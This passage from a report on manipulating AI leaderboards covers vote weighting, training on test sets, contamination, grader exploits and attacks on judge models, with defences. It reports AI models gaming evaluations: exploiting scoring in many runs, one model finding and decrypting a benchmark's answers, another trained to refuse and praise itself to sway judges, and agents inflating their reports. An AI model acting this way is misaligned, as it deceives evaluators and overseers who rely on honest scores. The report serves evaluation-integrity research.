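The operator can also shift the mix of questions, without any bad intent. When Arena began counting votes from converted chats in May 2026, the mix moved towards longer queries, harder prompts and coding. Arena added regression terms for two biases it had found in these votes, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the earlier replies in the chat. It also reweights battles to allow for how often it samples each model. These adjustments don't correct the mix of questions, and there may be no correct mix. Making the ranking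 depend less on who votes seems more practical than guessing at voters' motives.

### Weighting groups of questions equally

Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts, for example by language, and giving each group the same weight, though they did not test this. With equal weights, another 10,000 Hungarian prompts would make the Hungarian result more precise without increasing its weight.

Weighting groups equally would stop the simplest version of the attack, but anyone willing to forge votes would then target the smallest group, where each vote counts most. Suppose a site compares two models by their average win rate over 40 equally weighted languages, one of which has only 20 battles. A single vote in that language moves the average by 1/800. In one pool of 100,000 battles, it would move the win rate by 1/100,000, so equal weighting makes the vote 125 times as powerful.

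A minimum group size and fixed weights based on how people use the models would help. Somebody would still have to choose the groups, and a campaign could pick a type of question that the groups don't separate from others. If the site balances languages, for instance, an attacker can flood the English group with poetry.

### Smoothing the scores

The other proposal from Fleisig and colleagues avoids fixed groups by measuring how similar answers and their prompts are. Each answer gets a score that adds up the strengths of the models behind all the answers in the dataset, counting similar answers more:

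score(x) = Σ exp(θ_z) × K(x, z).

Here θ_z is the strength of the model that wrote answer z, and K(x, z) is large when x and z are alike. The chance that an answer wins is its score divided by the sum of both answers' scores. Many similar battles raise the scores on both sides, so the authors expect each further win in the same area to count for less. The proposal is purely theoretical so far, and they warn that calculating the similarities may take a lot of computation.

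The simplest case gives some reason to doubt the method. Suppose models A and B each have one answer, with a similarity of 1 to itself and k to the other. However strong A becomes, its chance of winning under the formula is at most 1/(1 + k), which is 67% if k is 0.5. If voters prefer A's answer 80% of the time, the best fit raises A's strength as far as the formula's penalty on extreme values allows, so the smoothing would exaggerate A's lead instead of limiting it. In a real dataset, other battles would limit A's strength, but a site should test the method on past votes before relying on it.

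## How many datasets must a developer train on to top a benchmark suite?

The questions in a benchmark suite are often public, so a developer can train its model on them. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a suite's datasets a developer would have to train on to reach first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of 24 reasoning tasks, the developer of a typical model would have to train on 13 tasks if the suite ranks models by average score, and 22 if it ranks them by mean win rate. The researchers proved formulas for the number of datasets and applied them to published scores, without training any models.

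### Datasets as voters

Gordienko and colleagues treat a suite as an election. Each dataset is a voter whose ballot ranks the models by score, and the aggregation rule combines the ballots into one ranking. A developer that trains on a dataset moves its model up that dataset's ballot without changing the order of the other models.

Election theorists call this problem "shift bribery", in which a briber pays voters to move one candidate up their ballots. In the version that fits benchmarks, each voter charges a fixed price however far the candidate moves, so first place costs no more than a smaller move. The paper proves that training on test datasets is exactly this version of the problem under any rule, such as mean win rate, that uses only the order of the models on each dataset and never penalises a model for moving up. The mean and the median use the scores themselves, so the paper analyses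 them separately.

Instance-level robustness is the fewest datasets a developer must train on for its model to top a given benchmark suite, counting a tie for first place as success. It is the equivalent of the margin of victory, a common measure of how secure an election result is, which counts the fewest voters who would have to change their votes to change the outcome. Each model has its own value, which is zero for the leader and infinite for a model that would still be behind after training on every dataset.

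### What NP-hardness protects against

Gordienko and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of datasets a developer must train on to top the suite is NP-hard under the Borda count, where each dataset acts as a ballot. The same holds for mean win rate, which produces the same ranking when no two models tie on a dataset. NP-hard means that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The problem is hard because a dataset that helps the developer's model overtake one rival may not help it overtake another, and the set must put it ahead of every rival.

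This gives a real leaderboard almost no protection, because the theorem concerns the worst case and a developer can make do with a set that is nearly the cheapest. When all datasets cost the same, a known algorithm quickly finds a set whose size is at most 1.5 times the minimum, plus one. If four datasets are enough, it finds a set of seven or fewer. Real suites are also small. A suite of 24 datasets has about 17 million possible sets, few enough for a computer to try them all. Gordienko and colleagues found the exact minimum for every model on two suites, and their whole analysis ran on a laptop in no more than two hours.

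### Counting datasets under the mean

Under the mean, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. If a suite has m datasets and the target's average is some number of points behind the leader's, the target must gain m times that deficit in total. The developer ranks the datasets by how many points the model could gain on each, then adds them up from the largest until the total is high enough:

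k = the smallest number for which G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ ≥ m × deficit.

G₁ is the largest possible gain, G₂ the next largest, and so on. Suppose a suite has five datasets and the target's average score is 4 points behind, so it needs 20 more points in total. Its possible gains are 15, 8, 5, 3 and 2 points. G₁ is less than 20, but G₁ + G₂ is 23, so the developer must train on two datasets.

For a weighted average, the developer would first multiply each gain by the dataset's weight. A small dataset with a large weight can therefore be very attractive. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, for example, the 40 CritPt questions are worth 10 points. If a model already answers 30% of them correctly, its developer could gain the other 7 points by training on the questions, if it could obtain them.

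### Median, majority and mean win rate

If a suite ranks models by median, a model's score is its middle result across the datasets. When the number of datasets is even, Gordienko and colleagues use the higher of the two middle results. The target model therefore needs to match or beat the highest median among its rivals on about half the datasets. On a suite of 24, it must do so on 12, so if it already does on four, the developer must train on eight more. Results far above that level count no more than results that just reach it.

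Under pairwise majority, the target must do at least as well as each rival on at least half the datasets, though the half can differ for each rival. Sometimes no model meets this standard, because model A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. On both suites in the study, one model beat every other.

Under these two rules, if training produces perfect scores, then training on half the datasets (rounded up) is always enough, however weak the model was, because no rival can beat it on that half. A developer therefore needs to train on at most 12 datasets in a suite of 24, and 29 in a suite of 57.

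Mean win rate has no such ceiling. A model's win rate on a dataset is the share of listed models, itself included, that it equals or beats, and the suite averages these shares across datasets. Suppose the leader of a 24-dataset suite has a mean win rate of 95% and the target has 50% on every dataset. To close the gap, the target needs 24 × 45 = 1,080 percentage points in total. Taking first place on a dataset adds 50 points, so the target must do this on 22 datasets.

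If the same suite ranked models by average score, with the leader at 70% and the target at 40%, the target would need to gain 24 × 30 = 720 points across the suite. Each perfect score would add 60 points, so 12 datasets would be enough. A perfect score puts the target 30 points above the leader's average, and that surplus makes up for datasets on which the target is still behind. Under mean win rate, the surplus is only 5 points because the leader is already close to the maximum.

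### Results on two suites

Gordienko and colleagues applied the formulas to MMLU, a general-knowledge test, using scores for 22 models on its 57 subjects. The scores came from HELM, a set of evaluations run by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. For BIG-Bench Hard, they used 4,507 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They took each model in turn as the target. The table gives the median number of datasets needed for all models and for the top quarter by average score.

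| Aggregation rule | MMLU, all models | MMLU, top quarter | BIG-Bench Hard, all models | BIG-Bench Hard, top quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 6.5 | 13 (54%) | 9 |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 9.5 | 12 (50%) | 10 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 18 | 12 (50%) | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 21 | 22 (92%) | 18 |

The top quarter of models is a better guide to the risk, since few developers would try to turn a mid-ranked model into the leader. Models in the top quarter need far fewer datasets, but mean win rate is still the hardest rule to manipulate. On BIG-Bench Hard, models with more than 40 billion parameters would typically need to train on 8 tasks if the ranking uses the mean score and 14 if it uses mean win rate.

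Under the mean, three of the 22 models (14%) could reach first place on MMLU with training on five subjects or fewer. The count falls to two (9%) under the median and one (5%) under either mean win rate or pairwise majority. Each count includes the existing leader, which needs no training, so two challengers could win under the mean, one under the median and none under the other two rules.

On BIG-Bench Hard, about 1% of models could reach first place by training on five or fewer tasks when scores are combined by mean or median, compared with 0.5% under mean win rate and 0.3% under pairwise majority. With ten tasks, the share rises to 19% under the mean and 3% under mean win rate.

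Many of the 4,507 entries are variants of one another. When the researchers kept only the best model from each Hugging Face account, leaving 718, the typical number of datasets needed under mean win rate fell from 22 to 21, and the other numbers did not change. The advantage of mean win rate is empirical and does not always hold. For 15 models on BIG-Bench Hard, mean win rate was easier to manipulate than the mean.

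### How far the assumptions hold

The calculations assume that a model scores 100% on every dataset it trains on, and the results under the mean depend heavily on this assumption. In the five-dataset example, if training achieved only half of each possible gain, training on all five datasets would add 16.5 points, short of the 20 needed.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, provide some evidence on how large real gains are. They analysed versions of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. After correcting for differences in difficulty, they found that training on a test set raised accuracy on the original questions by about 19 points more than on reworded ones. This difference measures only the gain from memorising the wording, so the full gain may have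 been larger. But if a developer could gain only 19 points per dataset, training on all 24 datasets would give the target in the earlier example at most 456 of the 720 points it needed.

Mean win rate depends less on perfect scores than the mean does, because the target only has to beat the best rival on a dataset, by any margin. With smaller, more realistic gains, the number of datasets needed could therefore rise faster under the mean than under mean win rate, and the gap between the two rules could shrink.

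The second assumption is that training on one dataset leaves the scores on all the others unchanged. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that training on leaked data can make a model worse at other tasks. If training on the two best datasets in the five-dataset example lowered the model's score by 2 points on each of the other three, its net gain would be 17 points and the developer would need a third dataset. But training can also raise scores on related datasets, which seems likely for MMLU subjects that overlap. If training on the first dataset instead added 1.25 points on each of the other four, that dataset alone would be enough. The published numbers could therefore be too high or too low.

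The third assumption, that all datasets cost the same, is the easiest to relax. MMLU subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions. When Gordienko and colleagues counted questions instead of subjects, the typical manipulation cost was 2,307 questions (16% of the test) under the mean and 8,446 (60%) under mean win rate. They point out that the number of test questions does not measure what training on a dataset costs.

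Training on those 2,307 questions would probably cost little, since each of Singh and colleagues' training runs on arena data used about 166,000 examples, 72 times as many. Obtaining the questions may be harder if they are private, and each extra dataset gives outsiders another chance to notice that the model was trained on the test questions.

### The drawback of mean win rate

A model's rank by mean win rate depends on which other models are listed, the same weakness that let copies of a third model reorder an arena. Suppose B leads A by beating it on two of three datasets, and a third model, C, loses to both on all three. If somebody adds two models that score between A and B on the dataset where A wins and below both on the others, A takes the lead with a mean win rate of 83% to B's 75%.

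A suite that ranks models by mean win rate is therefore harder to manipulate by training on its datasets, but it may be easier to manipulate by submitting extra models. The risk from extra models is small if the operator chooses which models to include and much larger if anyone can submit one. Pairwise majority avoids this risk when comparing any two models, because their order depends only on their own scores. It was also nearly as hard to manipulate as mean win rate for the top quarter of models on MMLU, but it can fail to produce a winner.

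HELM originally used mean win rate because its tests measured performance on different scales, which makes scores awkward to average. In 2023, *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, a study of HELM, called mean win rate "unreliable and gameable". The new HELM Capabilities leaderboard switched to mean scores in March 2025. Its developers objected that mean win rate depends on which models are listed and is very sensitive to small differences in scores. Both are good reasons, but the change also made the leaderboard easier to top by training on its tests, as Gordienko and colleagues measure it. According to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, so the scoring method is unlikely to change soon.

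### Contamination in recent models

Developers can also train on test questions by accident, because the questions appear in the web text they collect. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four public base models (models that have not yet been trained to chat) for contamination on 20 benchmarks. They gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. They counted a test item as leaked if the model wrote out another question from the same test with its options and correct answer.

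Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It also copied a spelling mistake from HumanEval. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% and 1%. This is a documented case of contamination and is hard to explain any other way, but it does not show that anyone at Baidu trained on the tests on purpose.

It is less certain whether ERNIE owes its rank to the leaks. It had the highest average of the four models, at 85.2%. When Qin and colleagues marked every leaked item as wrong, its average fell to 68.6%, the lowest of the four. This measure is deliberately harsh, because the model might have solved many of those items without the leak. On GSM8K, the published figures imply that ERNIE answered about 92% of the leaked questions correctly and 86% of the others. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions,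 the difference was much larger, at 76% against 50%.

If each model is scored only on the items it did not leak, ERNIE averages about 84% and is still first by roughly four points. This measure is probably too lenient, because a model may have memorised items that it did not write out. ERNIE is first by this measure but not by the other, and the data are not enough to determine which is more accurate.

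The rankings of earlier models give less cause for concern. Xiao and Cheng compared 47 public models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Contamination had apparently raised most scores by similar amounts. But models that researchers deliberately trained on the GSM8K test fell 10 or 17 places on reworded questions in the two strongest conditions. Training on a test gives a developer an advantage when its rivals have avoided that test, but not when the contamination is shared.

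Agent benchmarks have a similar problem, because their tests are often hidden from the model during the task but may still be available on the web. Qin and colleagues gave Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. On nine tasks, the model's output included requirements that seemed to come from the hidden tests, since they were in neither its instructions nor anything it had read. The same happened with its predecessor on one task. An automatic judge made these counts, so some may be wrong.

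Flawed tests can give a model that has seen the answers an even larger advantage over one that is merely good at programming. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and released it in August 2024. It retired the benchmark in February 2026, as Ganhotra (2026) recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that models repeatedly failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026). Some tests checked for features that the task never mentioned. In one case, the code had to include a parameter with a specific name that the model had no way to work out. GPT-5.2 passed because it had memorized the name from a later version of the software.

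### Graders that give marks for unsolved tasks

A developer may not need the test questions if an agent can exploit flaws in the program that grades it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a tool that uses a coding agent to look for such flaws. On nine of the ten popular agent benchmarks tested, BenchJack achieved a near-perfect score without solving a single task, and on SWE-bench Verified it needed only nine lines of code to do so.

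BenchJack found 219 flaws, most of which affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. The most damaging ones arose because the agent and the grader shared a working environment, or because the grader relied on results that the agent could alter. The researchers were trying to break the benchmarks, so their demonstrations show that an easy attack exists, but not that any developer has used it.

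Such an exploit fits Gordienko and colleagues' assumptions better than training does, because it can produce a perfect score on one benchmark without making the model worse at anything else. A developer would have to explain a score of 100%, so it would be more likely to use the exploit on only some tasks. That could be enough to reach first place on a closely contested leaderboard.

The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the official fixes in the software's version history. Without those answers its score would be about 61%, although it might have solved some of those tasks without copying. Models also exploit scoring without encouragement from a developer. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in more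 than 30% of evaluation runs.

A suite's manipulation cost can fall even if nobody changes the suite, because the skill needed to exploit its flaws is becoming more common. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) points out that a flaw can be harmless when a benchmark first appears and become exploitable as agents improve. In a case described by Huxiu, Claude Opus 4.6 searched hundreds of times for the answer to a question in BrowseComp, a test of web research. It then considered whether it was taking a benchmark, and found and decrypted the answers to all 1,266 questions.

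Repairs work on some benchmarks. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent fix each flaw and then ran BenchJack again. The original exploit almost always stopped working, but on six of the ten benchmarks BenchJack found new exploits that worked on more than half as many tasks as before. The other four had safer designs. After up to three rounds of repairs, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of their tasks, and none on WebArena and OSWorld.

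The more reliable solution is to keep the grader where the agent cannot reach it. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a system that does this for two coding benchmarks. Its grades matched the original graders' on 98.7% of comparisons, and it blocked every attack the researchers tried. It does not prevent contamination, because both benchmarks have public tests and an agent can still learn the expected outputs and reproduce them without solving the task.

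### Scores that nobody has checked

The easiest way to top a leaderboard is to report a false score, and some leaderboards have few safeguards against this. Hugging Face's official benchmark leaderboards collect scores from files that developers attach to their own models. Hugging Face can mark a score as verified if the evaluation ran on its own computers. *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (Blanco, 2026) reports that in October 2026, VIDRAFT, a company that develops models, checked all 1,108 results on 44 of these leaderboards and found none marked as verified.

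An unverified score may be accurate, and the audit did not report any false ones. VIDRAFT has an interest in the subject, since its model was first on 11 of the 44 leaderboards, with scores that were unverified like all the others. But it published its margins, and four of the 11 were below half a point. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, its lead was 0.12 points, or about 14 questions. The standard error was about 0.42 points, so a falsely claimed lead of that size would look like chance.

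A developer can also gain more than that without reporting anything false. On AIME 2026, a maths competition, VIDRAFT's model had an average accuracy of 98.75%, but it scored 100% when it answered each question 16 times and submitted its most common answer. The 1.25-point difference is larger than five of VIDRAFT's 11 leads. Readers can allow for this only if the developer describes its method, and 16 of the 44 top entries had no notes.

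Agent scores are even harder to compare, because they also depend on the tools and instructions the agent receives. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that developers often publish such scores with very little information about the setup. A developer that tries several setups and reports the best one gains in the same way as one that tests several private variants on an arena, but without training anything.

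## How cheaply can a judge model be swayed?

A judge model reads text that the competing models write, so an attacker can influence it without needing accounts, voters or favorable matchups. In experiments, this has cost between about $1 for one document and perhaps $18,000 for training a small model that routinely sways judges. These results all come from researchers testing judges, not from developers caught cheating.

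### How a judge turns answers into a ranking

On Arena-Hard, the judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and a model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) describes two other widely used benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 works the same way, with 805 prompts. MT-Bench has no baseline, and its judge scores each answer from 1 to 10.

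Judge models are cheap to run, and an attacker who wants to practise on one pays the same prices as anyone else. In *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for judge models, one comparison costs $0.0023 with Gemma 4 31B and more than ten times as much with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the top-ranked judge. At those prices, judging a model on all 500 Arena-Hard prompts, showing each pair of answers in both orders, would cost about $2.30 with Gemma and more than $23 with Gemini.

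### One answer to every question

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested a "null model", which gives the same answer to every question without reading it, on three benchmarks judged by a GPT-4 model. Answers containing only self-praise or an instruction to pick them won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. The researchers then wrote an answer that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, which confused the judge about what it was comparing. Finally, they added text to the answer and used a program to change that text at random, keeping the changes that made the judge more likely to choose the answer.

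| Benchmark | Best verified model, October 2024 | Constant answer, written by hand | Constant answer after the search | Judge verdicts needed for the search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% | 3,840 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% | 768 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 256 |

The last column is the number of practice questions times the number of search steps. It would double if the program tried every change in both answer orders. At the *RankJudge* prices, 3,840 verdicts would cost about $9 with Gemma or more than $88 with Gemini. The 2024 GPT-4 judge was priced differently, so these figures are only a guide to what a similar search would cost now.

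AlpacaEval's length correction made the problem worse. It estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's, so that longer answers don't raise the score. The constant answer was short, and the correction raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

Keeping the test questions secret would not have helped either, because the program was tuned on questions from a different public dataset. A person would notice the trick after reading one or two answers, but an attacker could hide it better. When the researchers attached the same kind of text to ordinary GPT-3.5 answers and used Llama 3 models as judges, the win rate rose above 90%.

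### Scoring alone or in pairs

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) showed in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* that adding a few words to a text can raise the score a judge model gives it. They used a small open model as the judge while searching for short phrases that would raise the score of any text when added to the end. Four words raised that model's average score for dialogue responses from 2.93 to 4.63 out of 5. Some of the phrases also raised the scores given by larger judges that weren't used in the search, including GPT-3.5.

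The same method achieved little when the practice judge compared two texts. The best phrase raised the attacked text's average chance of winning from 50% to 57%, and the others raised it to between 51% and 54%. Paired comparisons are harder to manipulate because the phrase must make a text look better than the one beside it, not just good. But the null model won on two benchmarks that use paired comparisons, so comparing in pairs stops a crude attack but not a more careful one.

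### Are newer judges harder to fool?

Newer judges are much harder to fool with the simplest tricks, though the improvement is uneven. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found one such trick by accident, when a model in training stopped solving problems and began replying with a stock opening phrase. The judge marked these replies as correct even though it had been given the correct answer.

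The researchers then gave ten nearly empty replies, some of them a single punctuation mark, to a range of judges. On questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted 66% of them on average, GPT-4o accepted 10%, and OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted less than 1%. Larger models were not always harder to fool. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted 51%, while the 7-billion version accepted 9%.

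Judges that grade agents have a related weakness, because they often read the agent's own account of its work, which the agent can make more flattering at almost no cost. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) altered those accounts and measured how often judges passed failed tasks. Invented reports of progress raised that rate by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. The newer o4-mini was less affected, but one kind of alteration still raised its rate by 7.5 points, more than doubling it.

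Training a model against a judge costs far more but works against much stronger judges. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to score well with a judge that reasons before scoring. The model learned to refuse requests, invent a justification, and praise itself for refusing. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, it won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models such as o4-mini. The judge in that test, GPT-4.1, was not used in the training.

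The researchers had tried to prevent this kind of output by adding a rule to the training judge's instructions. When they trained models against judges that did not reason, the tricks worked only on the training judge, and a stronger judge gave the models lower scores.

The paper gives enough detail for a rough cost estimate. Training the model took 64 A100 chips about 120 hours, or 7,680 chip-hours, half of them to run the judge. Training the judge probably took another 800 to 1,500 chip-hours. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the total is around $18,000. A large developer could easily afford that, and the finished model needs no further work for each new question. But a model that refuses to write stories is useless to customers, so a developer would want to train it to please judges in a less obvious way, and nobody has estimated how much that would cost.

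### A dollar to reword an abstract

The clearest published price for swaying a judge model comes from scientific peer review. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reworded only the papers' abstracts. A language model proposed four new versions in each of five rounds, an AI reviewer rated each version about six times, and the highest-rated version went into the next round. This took about five minutes and cost about $1 per paper.

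The main test used 80 papers that two conferences had rejected. The attack counted as a success if the ratings in eight new reviews were higher than those in eight reviews of the original by more than chance would usually explain. It succeeded on about 38% of the papers, and where it did, the average rating rose by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini.

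The 38% counts a paper as a success if any of three styles of rewording worked, but the $1 seems to cover only one style. A fairer price may be $3 per paper, or about $8 per success. Testing three styles also makes a chance success more likely, which could account for up to 15 of the 38 percentage points, but the rest is a real effect. *Review Arcade* (2026) also found that repeated rewording raised AI review scores when the instructions ruled out profound changes to the content, though it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from gaming and how much from better writing.

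The attack was weaker on 20 published journal papers, where the abstract is a smaller part of the text. It succeeded on 20% of them with Gemini 3 Flash and on 5% with GPT-5.4 Mini, which is one paper and about what chance would produce. Spending more seems to help. On one conference paper, a budget 17 times as large increased the gain from half a point to about one and a half points.

The study concerns papers, and leaderboards differ in several ways. An author needs only one favourable review, while a developer needs an advantage across hundreds of answers. If the prompts are public and the developer submits its own answers, it could reword each one separately. At $1 each, this would cost $500 for Arena-Hard, and probably less because the answers are shorter than papers. If the operator runs the model, the developer has to train the preferred wording into it. The AI reviewers also gave absolute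 scores, the format that Raina and colleagues found easier to manipulate.

Wording tuned for one reviewer also worked on others, and this is the finding most likely to carry over. When Li and colleagues tried their abstracts on different models and with different review instructions, the attack succeeded less often, but the gain when it succeeded was about as large.

### Preference for a judge's own family

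A developer may gain from a judge without any attack, because the judge comes from the same model family as the developer's model. This effect is hard to measure. If a Qwen judge picks Qwen's answers more often than other models' answers, Qwen's answers may just be better.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separates a judge's bias toward its own family from the quality of that family's answers by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Four open model families judged their own and one another's answers to 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. Every family did 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points better with its own judge than with the other three. A simpler comparison without this control would have found a 16-point bias for Qwen and none for Yi, mostly because Qwen's answers were better.

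The average advantage was 6.7 points, while the median gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0 was 1.09. The comparison only gives a sense of scale, because AlpacaEval uses a different judge and different models.

Judges may favor answers from their own model family partly because the text is familiar. Each word fragment in those answers was about twice as predictable to a judge as in other answers, and controlling for predictability reduced the measured family effect by 61%. If predictability causes the preference, a developer could gain some of the same advantage by training its model on text from the judge's family, though the study did not test this.

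In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of this bias. Removing the scoring guidelines did not weaken the bias, which suggests that rewriting them would not help much.

Other benchmarks show no clear family preference. On *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second with a Gemini judge but fifth with a Claude judge. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, looked for judges that failed their own family's answers less often and found no strong pattern. Like the simpler comparison above, this check can miss a judge's bias when its own family gives worse answers. Stronger evidence is that the models' relative results were similar whichever judge graded them, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone. Family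 preference therefore seems common but not universal, and an operator would have to measure it on its own benchmark.

### Length and position

The evidence on whether judges favor longer answers is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026, and found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). But in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), when people called a comparison a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. A preference for length that shows up mainly in close comparisons would still help someone manipulate a leaderboard, because those comparisons decide the order of similar models.

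The direction of length bias also depends on the judge. When *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers without improving them, Llama and two other judges favoured the padded versions, Claude leaned towards the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. As with human voters, a developer can change the length of its model's answers almost for free, but it needs to know which judge will score them to decide whether to lengthen or shorten them.

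Position bias is often larger. Norman and colleagues showed each judge every pair in both orders and measured how far its choices departed from an even split between the two positions. The departure was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose one position about 69% of the time. Qwen also gave nearly the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so consistent verdicts do not show that a judge is fair.

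A developer can rarely choose the order in which a judge sees the answers, and an operator can cancel a simple preference for one position by judging both orders and averaging the results. This costs twice as much and loses some information. Among the open judges that Awuni and colleagues tested, 55% of verdicts reversed when the answers swapped places, and each reversal became a tie. Swapping did not stop the null model from winning, because it was designed to win from either position.

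### What each defence adds to the cost

Hiding the judge's instructions barely lowered the null model's win rate. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, an answer that Zheng and colleagues developed using reworded instructions won 92% of comparisons under the real ones, compared with 95% for an answer developed using the real ones. Hiding which model is the judge should help more, because attacks succeed less often on judges they weren't developed on. But tricks that a model had learned from another judge also worked on GPT-4.1, and secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the ranking.

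**Rotating judges.** If an operator rotates among five judges, an attacker could practise on all five, raising the bill from $9 to $45. That figure may greatly understate the difficulty of finding one text that works on all of them, which the studies above did not test. Rotation also makes scores hard to compare. Ayyagari found that MT-Bench scores differed by about 2 points out of 10 depending on the judge, so the operator would have to rejudge every model after each change.

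Averaging scores across a panel of judges dilutes each judge's bias. If one of four equally weighted judges belongs to a model's family, a 6.7-point advantage from that judge shrinks to about 1.7 points, which is still more than the median gap at the top of AlpacaEval. When every leading developer has a judge on the panel, their advantages roughly cancel out, but smaller developers without one are at a disadvantage.

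Results also depend on the choice of judge. Ayyagari took 15 pairs of models with an expected winner. One judge picked the expected winner every time in 12 pairs, but every judge that assessed the pair did so in only eight. A developer that reports its own results could use such disagreement to pick a favourable setup. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates that trying many setups and reporting the best could gain 56 points on Arena's scale with one judge and one set of instructions, but 32 with an average over three judges and five sets of instructions. A panel must contain different models, though, because Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that a majority vote over repeated verdicts was not a reliable defence against empty replies.

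**Filters.** An operator can reject text that a language model finds unusually hard to predict. At best, this caught 85% of the texts containing Raina and colleagues' phrases, but the reported precision implies that it also flagged about 23% of the clean texts. It missed the handwritten null-model answer, and it would rarely catch reworded abstracts, which read about as naturally as the originals. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) struck a better balance between catching manipulated texts and flagging clean ones by asking a second language model to look for manipulation. One extra call per answer is cheap enough to use everywhere, but an attacker can practise on the detector too.

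**Reference answers.** Giving the judge a correct solution makes it harder to fool, provided the judge uses it. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples of empty openings, all marked as wrong, to a judge's 160,000 training examples. The resulting judges accepted almost none of the empty replies and agreed with people as well as before. For maths and factual questions, this defence probably gives the most protection for the effort. It offers little for creative writing, where no single answer is correct, and training against one type of trick may not stop others.

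A human spot check, in which a person reads a handful of answers, would catch the null model or a model that refuses to write stories. Attackers would then have to produce answers that also satisfy people, which rules out the cheapest attacks. Spot checks are much weaker against small biases. Telling a 6.7-point advantage from an even split takes more than 200 human verdicts by the usual 95% test, and careful readers often disagree. Awuni and colleagues kept labels from two annotators, who agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

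## How few votes hold up a ranking?

A ranking can rest on very few votes even when nobody has tampered with it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. In a public Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough. (This is a different team from Huang, Nasr and colleagues, who estimated the price of forged votes.)

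Two votes is far fewer than the 696 forged votes in the simulated attack on Arena. The top two models in this dataset were almost exactly tied, and the researchers could choose which votes to remove after seeing all of them.

### Finding the votes that matter

Nobody can try every possible set of votes. There are more than 10^194 ways to choose 57 votes, or 0.1%, from a dataset of this size, according to MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*. Huang, Shen and colleagues instead used influence functions, a statistical tool that estimates how far a result would move if one data point counted slightly less. In a Bradley-Terry ranking, removing one vote changes the gap between two models by about

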